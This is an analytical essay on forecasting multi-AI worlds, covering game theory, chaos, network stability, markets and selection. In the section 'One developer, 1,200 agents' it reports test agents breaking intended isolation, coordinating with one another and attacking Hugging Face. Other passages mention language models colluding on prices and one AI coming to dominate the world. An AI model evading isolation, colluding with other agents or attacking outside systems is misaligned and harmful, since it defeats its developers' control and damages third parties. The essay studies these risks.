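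Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and neither tested anything close to a superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But they chose tasks with clear right answers and believe the goals their models had learned had no serious flaws. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they worry bias would come to dominate as models become more capable.

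An AI that had taken over the world would already have completed an extremely long and difficult task, so it would probably be much more coherent than a typical model. This selection effect does not make it more plausible that the AI would have a single simple goal.

### One developer, 1,200 agents

An incident in July 2026 is one example of how a large number of AIs from one developer behave together. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents based on several of its models. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can take actions as well as write text. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within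 a few days, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents behaved quite uniformly once the attack began. More than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been communicating for at least four hours beforehand quickly joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A forecaster would have had 533 bits of uncertainty about who would join if each of the 533 had decided by tossing a coin, but only 1 bit if all of them were bound to make the same choice.

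However, they did not behave as one agent in every respect. They had to bargain over who would do what, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. They developed conventions for sharing equipment, but METR found that their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Their common origin did not make the attack easy to foresee, either. OpenAI had built the agents and chosen their tasks, but had planned for them to work alone.

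We can't tell from the incident how much of the uniformity came from the agents having the same developer. Many of them faced the same problem, a task that was impossible to complete as intended, and they could read each other's messages. A group of people in that position might also have conformed. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and some of the agents they counted may have joined the attack only briefly. But the case is relevant to the idea of keeping a goal stable by letting copies vote. Voting works only if the copies make their mistakes independently, and these agents mostly made the same choice once they could communicate.

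## Why would a world of many AIs be harder to anticipate?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had the same developer and, for a few days, much the same purpose. If rival companies and governments each had their own superintelligence, the AIs would probably have different goals, and the outcome would depend on how they dealt with one another. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bill Hibbard called the outcome of such competition "very difficult to predict".

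Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected each AI to serve its owners, so the AIs would rank possible outcomes differently. They might also disagree about the facts, because each would know most about the part of the world that its owners controlled. He was sure only that the result would depend on the values of the people the AIs served. He saw the choice between one AI and many as a dilemma, because nobody could be confident that many AIs would help people more than they harmed them, but the absolute power that came with a single AI would be a great temptation to abuse.

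Hibbard's view that competition among AIs would be very hard to foresee is only half of the claim that one AI would be easier to predict. He didn't say that a single AI's world would be foreseeable, and earlier in the same chapter he had called the consequences of AI above the human level impossible to predict, citing Vinge's "opaque wall". He also explained very little of his reasoning about competition, so most of the case has to come from game theory and experiments.

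He did suggest that the AIs might escape competition by negotiating a common goal. They would then act much like one agent, but a forecaster would have to predict the terms of the deal. Suppose each of two AIs has one of 256 equally likely goals, and they could weight the two goals in their bargain in any of 16 equally likely ways. If every combination leads to a different compromise, the forecaster has 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 bits of uncertainty about the common goal, compared with 8 bits for a single AI.

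### When the world responds

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what goes wrong when AIs interact. Developers usually train an AI on records of the past and test it on fixed problems. This works if the world keeps responding to each action as it did before. But once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AIs change their behaviour in response to it, so some of what it learned stops being true.

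In one imagined scenario, set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, three rival booking AIs have learned to make fake reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables while hundreds of people can't find anywhere to eat, even though every AI has done exactly what its developer asked.

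Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimization "self-undermining". The more an AI relies on a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour. Suppose that exploiting the pattern a little harder would gain the AI 3 points if nobody reacted, but the reactions make it lose 5. The training data don't include those reactions, so they show a gain of 3, but after release the AI has a net loss of 2.

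Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very clever AI would struggle to predict the reactions, because no past data can show how others will treat a system that has never existed, others may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many combinations of reactions to model. The lack of data matters less for an AI that keeps learning after its release. Trivedi and colleagues also concede that the reactions are "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". For example, someone could foresee that restaurants would respond to phantom bookings without knowing whether they would overbook or demand deposits.

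Their argument also applies to a single AI, since people and institutions would respond to it. They make this point against those who think one well-designed system would be safer. The difficulty of prediction depends on how much those responses can change the outcome. A dominant AI could override most of them, and a forecaster could then ignore them. In a world with many AIs, she has to predict the responses, the responses to those responses, and so on.

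### How much do the combinations matter?

If each AI has ten options, two AIs have 100 possible joint choices and ten AIs have 10 billion. A forecaster who thinks every choice equally likely has about 3.3 bits of uncertainty about one AI's choice, 6.6 about two AIs' choices and 33 about ten. It also becomes impractical to write down what each AI would gain from every joint choice. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) point out in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that for ten players with ten options each, this table would contain 100 billion numbers.

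Ten AIs can be harder to predict than one even when the number of possible plans is the same. If ten AIs each run a factory with ten options, there are 10 billion possible combinations, and there are just as many if one AI runs all ten factories. But the single AI chooses among them by one goal, so a forecaster who knows that goal only has to find the best plan. The ten AIs choose by ten goals, and the best choice for each may depend on what the other nine do. If each goal is drawn independently from 256 equally likely candidates, the forecaster has 80 bits of uncertainty about the goals of the ten AIs, compared with 8 bits for the single AI.

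Many of the combinations may also produce the same result. Suppose each of the ten AIs burns between 0 and 9 units of fuel, and the forecaster cares only about the total. There are 10 billion combinations but only 91 possible totals. If the AIs choose independently and at random, totals near the middle are far more likely than those at the extremes, and she has about 5.2 bits of uncertainty about the total. That is more than the 3.3 bits for one AI's choice, but far less than the 33 bits for all ten choices.

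Rival AIs may deliberately make themselves hard to predict. Hibbard worried that an AI could be harmed if a hostile AI with more computing power predicted its actions, so he proposed adding some randomness to its choices. A dominant AI would need this much less, because nobody could use a correct prediction to defeat it.

### Too many equilibria

To predict what several agents will do when each responds to the others, game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium is a useful forecast when there is only one, but there are often many.

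Suppose two AIs must each decide whether to build weapons. If both refrain, each gets 3 points. If both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. If they play only once, each does better by arming, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to arm.

Now suppose they play repeatedly, with no known last round, and each values a point in the next round at δ points today, where δ is less than one. Each refrains until either one arms, then arms in every later round. An AI that always refrains gets 3 points per round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, while one that arms first gets 5 points now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). If δ is at least 1/2, refraining is at least as good as arming, so lasting peace is now an equilibrium.

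But permanent arming is still an equilibrium, because neither AI gains by disarming alone. The arrangement can also be lopsided. The first AI might arm in every third round while the second always refrains, so that the first averages about 3.67 points a round and the second 2. The second accepts this because the first would otherwise arm forever and leave it with 1.

A game theory result called the folk theorem covers all such cases. If the players are patient enough and can see what the others have done, they can sustain any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. Here each AI can guarantee itself 1 point. If you plot every pair of averages that the two AIs could achieve, both get more than 1 point in two-thirds of the area. A forecaster who thought all the pairs equally likely would therefore remove only about 0.6 bits of uncertainty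 by assuming an equilibrium. Patience makes prediction harder, and an AI that expects to exist for millions of years has good reason to be patient.

Two superintelligences might talk and agree not to keep arming forever, since both prefer peace, but they would still have to divide the gains. Even among the agreements that waste nothing, one AI's average payoff could be anywhere from 1 to about 4.33, depending on how the gains are split. The rules of the game don't determine the split, so a forecaster needs to know about the AIs' history, bargaining skills or ideas of fairness.

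Trivedi and colleagues add that small details, such as when and how widely an AI first comes into use, could decide which equilibrium a society reaches. The long run can be easier to forecast, because in models where agents occasionally make mistakes, the equilibria that best survive those mistakes are the most likely. But in some of these models, the time needed to reach them grows exponentially with the number of agents.

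Finding an equilibrium can be very hard. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) compares noughts and crosses, which has 765 possible positions, with chess, which has roughly 10^47. Nobody knows what perfect play in chess looks like. Sanders and colleagues note that complicated games typically have many equilibria, and the time the best known methods take to find even one grows exponentially with the size of the game. If a method took one second for a game with ten options and twice as long for each further option, it would take about 36 million years for a game with sixty.

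Superintelligent AIs might have better methods for finding an equilibrium, and the games they faced might be easier than the worst case. But if they couldn't find one either, a forecaster would have no good reason to assume they were playing an equilibrium.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Players who don't start at an equilibrium might still learn their way to one. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, tested this idea on rock-paper-scissors. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move at random a third of the time. In their model, each player gradually shifts towards moves that have been doing well:

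rate of change of x = x × (payoff of the move − player's average payoff)

where x is how often the player chooses the move. If a player chooses rock half the time and rock is earning 0.2 points more than the player's average, its share rises at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time.

A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Sato and colleagues also let a tie give one player a small bonus, ε, at the other's expense. The players never settled at the equilibrium. With no bonus, their habits moved in regular loops. With a bonus, the motion could be chaotic, meaning that it followed fixed rules but tiny differences at the start grew exponentially. Sato and colleagues gave detailed measurements for five starting points, and the motion was chaotic from three of them with ε at 0.25 and from four with ε at 0.5. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that nobody could tell in advance which kind would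 follow from an arbitrary starting point.

Better measurement helps little in predicting a chaotic system. If an error grows as e^t, an error of one part in a million fills the whole range of possibilities when e^t reaches a million, at about t = 14. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only about 7 units of time.

In rock-paper-scissors, the errors grew much more slowly. The fastest growth that Sato and colleagues measured was about e^(0.06t), so an error of one in a million would take about 224 units of time to fill the range, and measuring a thousand times more precisely would add about 112. How long that is depends on how quickly the players learn. The forecaster could predict about two centuries ahead if one unit were a year, but less than four minutes ahead if AIs adjusted so quickly that a unit lasted one second.

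Even then, the forecaster could predict each player's average payoff over a long period, which in this game is the same as at the equilibrium. But the payoff would vary a lot from one moment to the next, and the forecaster could not predict which moves a player would favour on a given day.

Superintelligent players might still cycle through strategies, even if they reason about one another. Frey and Goldstone (2013), in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, tested groups of people on a game similar to rock-paper-scissors that rewards players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the rest. The players reasoned about one another, which economists have argued makes people settle into an equilibrium more quickly, but their choices went round in stable cycles. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also found lasting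 cycles when people played rock-paper-scissors against randomly chosen opponents, and explained them with a simple model of how individuals respond to wins, losses and ties.

These people's play cycled instead of settling at an equilibrium, and an observer can predict a cycle. A superintelligent rival could predict it too, and would exploit it until the others changed their behaviour. Sato and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently sophisticated learners would end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos, because any other pattern would give someone an advantage. If they are right, cleverer players would leave fewer patterns for a human forecaster to find. Even at the equilibrium, the forecaster would know how often each move occurred but would have about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about the next one, the maximum for three options.

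### What happens with more players?

Rock-paper-scissors is a special case, so Galla and Farmer generated two-player games with random payoffs and many possible moves. Sometimes the players settled down, sometimes they cycled, and sometimes their behaviour was so chaotic that Galla and Farmer called it "essentially random". Sanders and colleagues then increased the number of players.

In the model, each player scores every option by how well it would have done in the past. The player gradually forgets, so the old scores shrink by a fraction α in each round. β measures how strongly the player favours options with high scores. Forgetting pulls the players back towards treating all their options alike. If they forget quickly enough, play always settles into the same pattern, whatever they did at first.

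When the players had longer memories, chaos was common if their interests conflicted. If they tended to gain and lose together, they usually settled into one of several equilibria, but which one depended on where they had started.

More players made it harder to reach a single predictable result in either case. When the players' payoffs are unrelated and each player has a very large number of options, the calculations of Sanders and colleagues show that play can settle in one place only if

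α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players, e is about 2.718, and β is suitably scaled. The threshold is about 1.65 for two players and about 16.5 for 101. The larger group would have to forget ten times as fast, for the same β, to stay predictable. When interests conflict and there are a great many players, the threshold is nearly the same.

The chaotic games also alternated between quiet and turbulent periods, and a player might almost never use an option for a long time and then use it often. A forecaster who had seen only a quiet period might wrongly conclude that the players had settled down.

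Sanders and colleagues could simulate only small games. With five players, they could give each player just four options, and their formula matched the simulations less well than it did with two players and fifty options. More importantly, the payoffs were random and the players used one simple learning rule, whereas real AIs would face games with more structure and could change how they learn. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos is possible even with two players and two options each, but leaves open whether more sophisticated learners would behave the same way.

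Even AIs with closely aligned interests can behave chaotically. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, proved this for a very large population that repeatedly chooses between two options, such as two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers take it. Suppose the roads are equally fast when 60 per cent of drivers take the first. In the simplest version of the model, everyone learns at the same speed, and the share x on the first road changes each day by the rule

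log-odds tomorrow = log-odds today − a(x − 0.6)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), and a is the speed of learning. If drivers learn slowly, the share settles at 60 per cent. If a is 20 and the share starts at 50 per cent, it goes to 88 per cent, then 3, then almost 100, then 47, because drivers avoid the road that was crowded the day before and so crowd the other one. Bielawski and colleagues proved that, whenever the two roads differ in capacity, fast enough learning leads to chaos.

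Yet the share averages exactly 60 per cent over the long run. Under the rule, the log-odds fall after any day when the share is above 60 per cent and rise after any day when it is below. Because the log-odds stay within limits, these changes must cancel out over time. The five shares in the example already average about 57 per cent.

A single AI directing all the traffic could send 60 per cent of drivers down the first road every day, so a forecaster would know both the daily figure and the average. If many AIs chose for themselves, she would still know the average, but the daily figure could vary chaotically and her forecast for tomorrow could be very wrong. Bielawski and colleagues proved that this chaos would also make drivers lose more time on average.

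### Do larger networks become unstable?

A world of many AIs might settle into a balance and still not keep it. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May worked out when a large random network can recover from small disturbances. His model has S species, each of which would return to its normal numbers if left alone. Each species affects a random fraction C of the others. The effects are random too, averaging zero, with a typical strength of σ relative to how fast a species recovers by itself. When S is large, the network is almost certain to be stable if

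σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

Suppose the species are AIs. With S = 100 and C = 0.1, each AI affects about ten others, and the network is stable if σ is below about 0.32. With 200 AIs and the same C, each affects about twenty others, and σ must be below about 0.22. If σ is 0.3, the smaller network recovers from small disturbances and the larger one doesn't, even though a typical effect is equally strong in both. But if each of the 200 AIs still affects only ten others, C falls to 0.05 and the limit stays at about 0.32. For a given σ, stability in this model therefore depends on how many others each AI affects rather than on the total number of AIs.

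The usual objection is that real networks are not random, and an example with two AIs shows why this matters. Suppose each returns to its normal level of armament at a rate of 1 when left alone, and responds to the other's build-up with a strength of 2. If both respond by building up, a small increase grows as e^t, which is an arms race. If only the direction of one response changes, so that one AI builds up and the other backs down with the same strength, the levels swing up and down while the disturbance dies away as e^(−t). Designers could choose responses that dampen disturbances, and unstable arrangements may not last long enough for anyone to observe them.

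Existing automated systems give some reason to worry that many AIs could react in the same direction at once. Trivedi and colleagues cite an analysis of electricity grids in which many automated devices reacted to a price at the same time, then withdrew together when it jumped, which could make demand swing back and forth.

The range of outcomes may still be limited after the network loses stability. May's criterion concerns only small disturbances, and the network might settle into another balance nearby. Or one AI might gain enough from the upheaval to dominate. The forecaster would then again have to work out what a single AI wanted, but without knowing in advance which AI it would be.

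The broadest survey of such problems, the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways in which groups of AIs can fail: they may fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing, come into conflict, or cooperate when people would prefer them to compete. It also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely, including unstable dynamics and abilities or goals that appear only in the group. Forecasters can use such a list to decide what to look out for, but not to predict which failure will occur.

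### What groups of language models have done

Experiments can show whether a group of AIs does anything one wouldn't expect from its members' individual behaviour. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of language models come to agree on a name. Most trials used 24 copies of a model. The researchers repeatedly picked two at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters as the name. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see what had happened in its own last five turns, but wasn't told that it belonged to a group.

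Whole groups nevertheless came to use the same letter. With three of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested, groups agreed by about the fifteenth round, while groups using the fourth, the oldest, took longer. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement. All of this was predictable, since a simple mathematical model that researchers had already used to explain how people develop shared names closely matched how the groups reached agreement.

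The winning letter was harder to foresee. If all ten letters had been equally likely to win, the forecaster would have had 3.3 bits of uncertainty. But some won considerably more often than others, so watching enough groups would have reduced her uncertainty. She couldn't always have learned the groups' preferences by testing a single copy at the start. Two of the models showed no significant preference among the letters on their first turn, yet their groups still favoured some of them.

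Ashery and colleagues traced the bias by limiting the choice to two letters. A copy almost always repeated its letter after a success and switched after a failure. At first, copies did this equally for both letters, but by the third turn they no longer did. In one case, copies that had failed to match twice went back to their first choice, the letter M, 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, copies with the same history went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this led to more successes with one letter, which led more copies to use it.

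So the bias came from how individual copies responded to their memories, even though it didn't show up in a copy with no memories. Someone who had measured those responses for every possible history could have simulated the group and worked out its likely choice. But that can require a huge number of measurements. With two letters, each past turn has four possible combinations of choices, so there are 1,024 possible histories of five turns. With ten letters, each turn has 100 combinations, so there are 10 billion possible histories of five turns.

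Ashery and colleagues also tested whether an agreement would last. Groups left alone kept using the letter they had agreed on. The researchers then added copies that always used the other letter, and the whole group switched only when the number of added copies passed a threshold. The threshold was higher when the group had agreed on a letter it tended to favour. A forecaster who knew the threshold could predict the result quite well unless the number of added copies was close to it, when one or two more could change the result.

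Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices in simulated markets. The competing models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. One couldn't have deduced this from their instructions, but economists already knew it was possible, because high prices that each seller keeps up for fear of a price war are a textbook example of the folk theorem. The experiments showed that these models tended to reach that outcome.

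Groups of models don't always work against outsiders like this. Trivedi and colleagues mention an experiment in which competition between groups led language models to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They point out that the models could recognize their partners and that the rules never changed, conditions long known to favour cooperation. Rival superintelligences, however, could change the rules as they went along.

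## Could competition make many AIs easier to predict than one?

Competition can also make behaviour more regular. A baker can't keep selling bread for half of what it costs to make, and if he charges ten times the cost, he will lose his customers to the bakery next door. Someone who knows what flour and ovens cost can therefore predict the price of bread fairly well without knowing what bakers want. Bostrom granted in 1998 that economic rationality might similarly make some aspects of behaviour predictable after superintelligence, if several independent agents were competing.

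Bostrom returned to the subject in chapter 11 of his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary for an online reading group, he held that predicting a multipolar world requires an extra kind of information, about how the agents interact. But interaction can also limit what each agent does. Suppose an AI has one of 256 equally likely goals. If it rules alone, and each goal would lead it to use its resources differently, a forecaster has 8 bits of uncertainty about how it will use them. If rivals would ruin it unless it used them in one of four ways, the forecaster has at most 2 bits, whatever the AI's goal.

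### Wages and population from supply and demand

Robin Hanson has taken this kind of reasoning furthest. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of "ems", copies of human brains that run on computers and work for a living. He assumed strong competition and little regulation, then used ordinary supply and demand to work out wages and population.

Suppose it costs $1 an hour in hardware and electricity to run an em, and employers pay $5 an hour for its work. Anyone with a spare computer can make $4 an hour by running another copy, so people keep adding copies. The extra workers push the wage down until it is close to $1 and another copy is no longer profitable. If employers would hire 10 billion/w² ems at a wage of w dollars, they hire 400 million at $5 and 10 billion at $1. A forecaster can therefore predict the wage and the population without knowing what any em wants. If her estimate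 of demand is off by a factor of 16, her estimate of the population is too, but her estimate of the wage doesn't change.

A dominant AI could set the population at any level, so she would need to know its goal to predict either number. For these two quantities, competition makes a world of many minds easier to predict than a world with one ruler.

The calculation works only if anyone is free to make copies. A cartel or a government that limited copying could keep the wage at $5. Bostrom's forecasts in chapter 11, as *Superintelligence 17* lists them, also depend on cheap machines that can replace human workers, little regulation and strong protection of property. Human wages would then fall to about the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital would receive all the income. The population of digital minds would probably grow until resources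 ran short if new minds could draw on a common pool, but it might not if their parents had to provide for them.

So the population forecast depends on who has to support the young, which the law decides. Economists can use supply and demand to work out what follows from a law, but not to predict which laws a world of superintelligences would have. In 1998 Nielsen was doubtful about predicting institutions of this kind. Economists also disagree about whether machines will replace workers at all. The same summary quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks smart machines will always increase the demand for some kind of human work.

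### Who gets to the edge of space?

Hanson's earlier paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), applied competition to a much longer timescale. It imagines colonists spreading through "oases", which are stars or other places rich in resources. A colony grows at its oasis and then launches seeds, small craft that can start new colonies further out. The paper assumes that the colonists want different things, nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, and technology has stopped improving. After long enough, the only colonists still at the front are those who advance at the highest average speed they can sustain. Colonists with other priorities have fallen behind, so a forecaster doesn't need to know what the colonists originally wanted.

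The model gives a precise condition for the front. The number of seeds from one colony that survive to reach the next region is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. Suppose a colony can afford 1,000 seeds, and at a cautious speed one in 500 survives, so G is 2. Its seeds could fly faster, until only one in 1,000 survived, and the colony would still replace itself. Colonists who take this risk will pull ahead of those who don't. At a stable front there is nothing left to trade for speed, so G must be exactly 1. On average, one of all the seeds from an oasis founds a new colony, however many the colonists launch.

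Hanson also calculated how much sturdier seeds would be worth to the colonists. If the risk of destruction is the same for every mile of the journey, halving that risk raises a seed's chance of arriving from one in a trillion to one in a million, so one sturdier seed is worth a million plain ones. These predictions are surprisingly specific, given that nobody can describe the colonists' minds.

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, explained why he thought such forecasts possible. Genes, animals and tribes compete with little large-scale coordination, so biologists can predict the rough outlines of life from physical limits and natural selection. If a strong central government instead made sure for a million years that every colonist had the same personality, that personality could determine how colonization went. For example, colonists who all preferred slow expansion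 would expand slowly. This is close to the track hypothesis, but Hanson drew the opposite lesson because he thought it easier to predict the result of competition than the preferences of a ruler.

He gave his assumptions at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He called that very good for such a long-range forecast, which is fair, but it leaves up to a 95 per cent chance that they won't apply that widely. He said it was hard to predict anything about the colonists' art, languages or kinds of mind.

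### What selection leaves open

Selection makes a trait predictable only if the trait affects who wins. If 1,024 languages are equally good for running a colony, a race to the front will leave 10 bits of uncertainty about which one the winners speak. It will also leave uncertainty about how the winners treat one another, as long as that treatment doesn't slow them down.

Selection also acts most strongly at the front, which is a small part of the colonized space. If colonists have filled a sphere with a radius of 100,000 light years, the outermost 1,000 light years make up only about 3 per cent of its volume. In 1998 Hanson expected to find few colonists far behind the front, because those who had fallen behind would hurry to catch up. Ten years later, he pointed out that a colony could leave a few members behind with almost no loss of speed, and that their descendants could then fill the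 empty regions, changing them "from dead and empty to lively and full". He called the habits of the colonists who stayed behind somewhat arbitrary, since they would depend on details that are hard to anticipate. So whether most of the colonized universe is empty or crowded could depend on a trait that competition barely affects.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who discussed the draft on a mailing list, asked in 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders and leave the interior relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would have to build a model to find out.

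Competition also needs many generations to work. Suppose two kinds of colonist start out equally common, and one leaves 1 per cent more descendants per generation. After ten generations it is only about 10 per cent more common than the other, and it needs about 460 to become a hundred times as common. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists take short hops and so pass through many generations, whereas craft that travel very long distances would pass through only a few. Competition inside a civilization that used such craft might lead to different strategies. Selection also needs variation, and Hanson wrote a few days after his reply to Dai that it wasn't clear how much the colonists would mutate. An AI that copied its goal as carefully as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe might hardly mutate.

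People who reason from selection disagree about what it favours. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) models how cooperation and fairness evolve when each further gain is worth less than the last, and offers this as a possible reason why no aliens have shown up. It also notes that no population can keep growing exponentially in space, because everyone takes up room. Hanson instead considered colonists with varied values racing for unowned resources, and concluded that those left at the front would mainly value whatever kept them there and would use up the easiest resources. The two arguments make different assumptions about the competition, so a forecaster has to decide which assumptions fit before using either argument.

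Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in the 1998 exchange. He argued that people's expectations rest on regularities that come from evolution, large-scale physics and the game theory of mortals, and concluded that "none of these principles survive." He wrote that evolution sometimes does better than intelligent design, but not better than superintelligent design, which would override whatever evolution had favoured. He also asked whether superintelligences would have conflicting goals or limited resources, and whether there would be more than one distinct agent.

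Yudkowsky's questions are good and the answers matter, but he left them open. If several AIs want different things and there isn't enough matter for all of them, greater intelligence won't let them use the same matter for two purposes at once. Superintelligence could remove competition by removing one of these conditions, for example by enforcing a treaty, but it wouldn't make it safe for an AI to ignore any competition that remained. Yudkowsky's objection does rule out applying familiar results, such as those about the behaviour of animals or companies, directly to a world whose members can redesign themselves.

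### Markets without clever traders

The best experimental support for predicting a group without understanding its members comes from markets. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. Each market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Every buyer knew what a unit of the good was worth to it, and every seller knew what a unit would cost it, but none knew anyone else's figures. The markets were double auctions, in which buyers can raise their bids and sellers can lower their asking prices at any time, and a sale takes place when a bid meets an asking price.

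One version of the programs picked whole numbers between 1 and 200 at random. The other did the same within a budget limit, so no buyer could bid more than the good was worth to it and no seller could ask for less than its cost. Neither version remembered or learned anything. Gode and Sunder compared both with graduate business students trading under the same conditions.

They judged the markets by "allocative efficiency", the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. Suppose two buyers value a unit at $100 and $70, and two sellers can each supply one, at costs of $40 and $80. The most they can gain together is $60, if the $100 buyer trades with the $40 seller and the others do nothing. If the $70 buyer gets the $40 unit and the $100 buyer gets the $80 one, the trades gain $30 and $20, for a total of $50, or 83 per cent of the maximum. The price of each trade doesn't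 affect efficiency, because it only divides the gain between buyer and seller.

Ladley (2012) reports in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that both the students and the random programs with a budget limit came close to 99 per cent efficiency. Markets of programs without the limit were less efficient, and their prices did not settle. The results surprised Sunder (2023), who recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug. They found many, but none that changed the result.

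Random bids work so well because the budget limit gives an advantage to the traders with the most to gain. If a seller is asking $60, a random bid from the $100 buyer will be high enough about 40 per cent of the time, but one from the $70 buyer only about 14 per cent of the time. The auction rules and the buyers' limits mostly determine who trades. In a very simple model with one worthwhile trade and any number of less suitable traders, Sunder and Gode calculated that average efficiency would never fall below about 80 per cent.

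Another of Sunder's trials is more relevant to AIs that differ from one another. He asked his students to write programs to trade for them, and the twelve programs had little in common with each other or with how the students traded in person. Prices started near $100 but soon settled in the range that economic theory predicted, $82 to $86, although they remained more volatile than in the human market. An observer could therefore have used the theory to predict where prices would settle without being able to explain any of the programs.

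*Zero is Not Enough* later narrowed the claim, arguing that the results are artefacts of the experimental set-up and that traders need at least a simple kind of learning to match human markets. Imagine ten buyers who each value a unit at $100 and five sellers who can each supply one for $50. Half the buyers must go without, so theory predicts that they will bid the price up to $100. But buyers who bid at random will rarely offer that much, and most sales will be well below it. Every sale still produces a gain of $50, so the market can be fully efficient even when the price forecast is badly wrong.

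*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduced Gode and Sunder's results but found that they depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the market's rules. Ladley also cites a study in which efficiency dropped when traders could take part in several linked markets, as AIs in a large economy presumably would. If a market's rules matter more than its traders' intelligence, a forecaster can ignore the traders only while they can't change the rules.

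Efficiency also measures only the total gain, not who receives it, which we would need to know to predict how humans will fare. A single AI could distribute goods however it pleased, and Sunder notes that the efficiency of distribution by decree can be arbitrarily low. But if the AI's goal were to maximize the gains from trade, efficiency could reach 100 per cent. So a market makes the total gain easier to predict only for someone who doesn't know what the single AI would want.

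### Do the AIs' goals average out?

Competition isn't the only reason many AIs might be easier to predict. Random differences between them could cancel out, much as an insurance company can predict roughly how many of its customers' houses will burn down but not which ones. Suppose each of n AIs has a probability p of being aligned with human goals, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. If ρ is 0, learning that one AI is aligned reveals nothing about the others. If ρ is 1, either all are aligned or none are. The variance of the share that turn out to be aligned is

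p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far the share typically is from p.

If there is only one AI, with a 50 per cent chance of being aligned, the share of AIs that are aligned will be either 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is 0.5. With 100 independent AIs, each with the same chance, the standard deviation falls to 0.05, and the share will probably be between 45 and 55 per cent. But if the correlation between any two AIs' alignment (ρ) is 0.5, the standard deviation for 100 AIs is about 0.36, roughly the same as for two independent AIs, and even an infinite number would reduce it only to about 0.35.

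Shared training is an obvious source of correlation, since developers train their AIs on much the same data, copy one another's methods and may all make the same mistake. The AIs might also influence each other after release, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Hanson made the same point about his colonists, noting that the risk of a particular seed hitting an obstacle averages out across a wide front, unlike a risk common to a whole region. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure ρ for superintelligences that don't exist yet.

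Some correlation comes from the forecaster's own ignorance, even if the AIs have nothing to do with one another. The forecaster who thought alignment was either hard, with a 10 per cent chance of success, or easy, with a 90 per cent chance, gave each AI a 50 per cent chance overall. For her, the correlation between any two AIs is 0.64, because one success is evidence that alignment is easy. If there are 100 AIs, she should expect about 10 or about 90 of them to be aligned, and hardly ever 50. More AIs won't help her tell which case is true until she can observe some of them.

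A predictable share of aligned AIs doesn't always mean a predictable outcome, either. Suppose humans survive only if more than half of 100 equally powerful, independent AIs are aligned. If each AI has a 60 per cent chance of being aligned, humans have about a 97 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 60 per cent under a single AI. Uncertainty about whether they survive falls from 0.97 bits to about 0.18. If each AI has a 10 per cent chance, averaging also makes the outcome more certain, but the humans almost certainly die. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the outcome is still close to a coin toss, even though the aligned share can be predicted to within a few percentage points.

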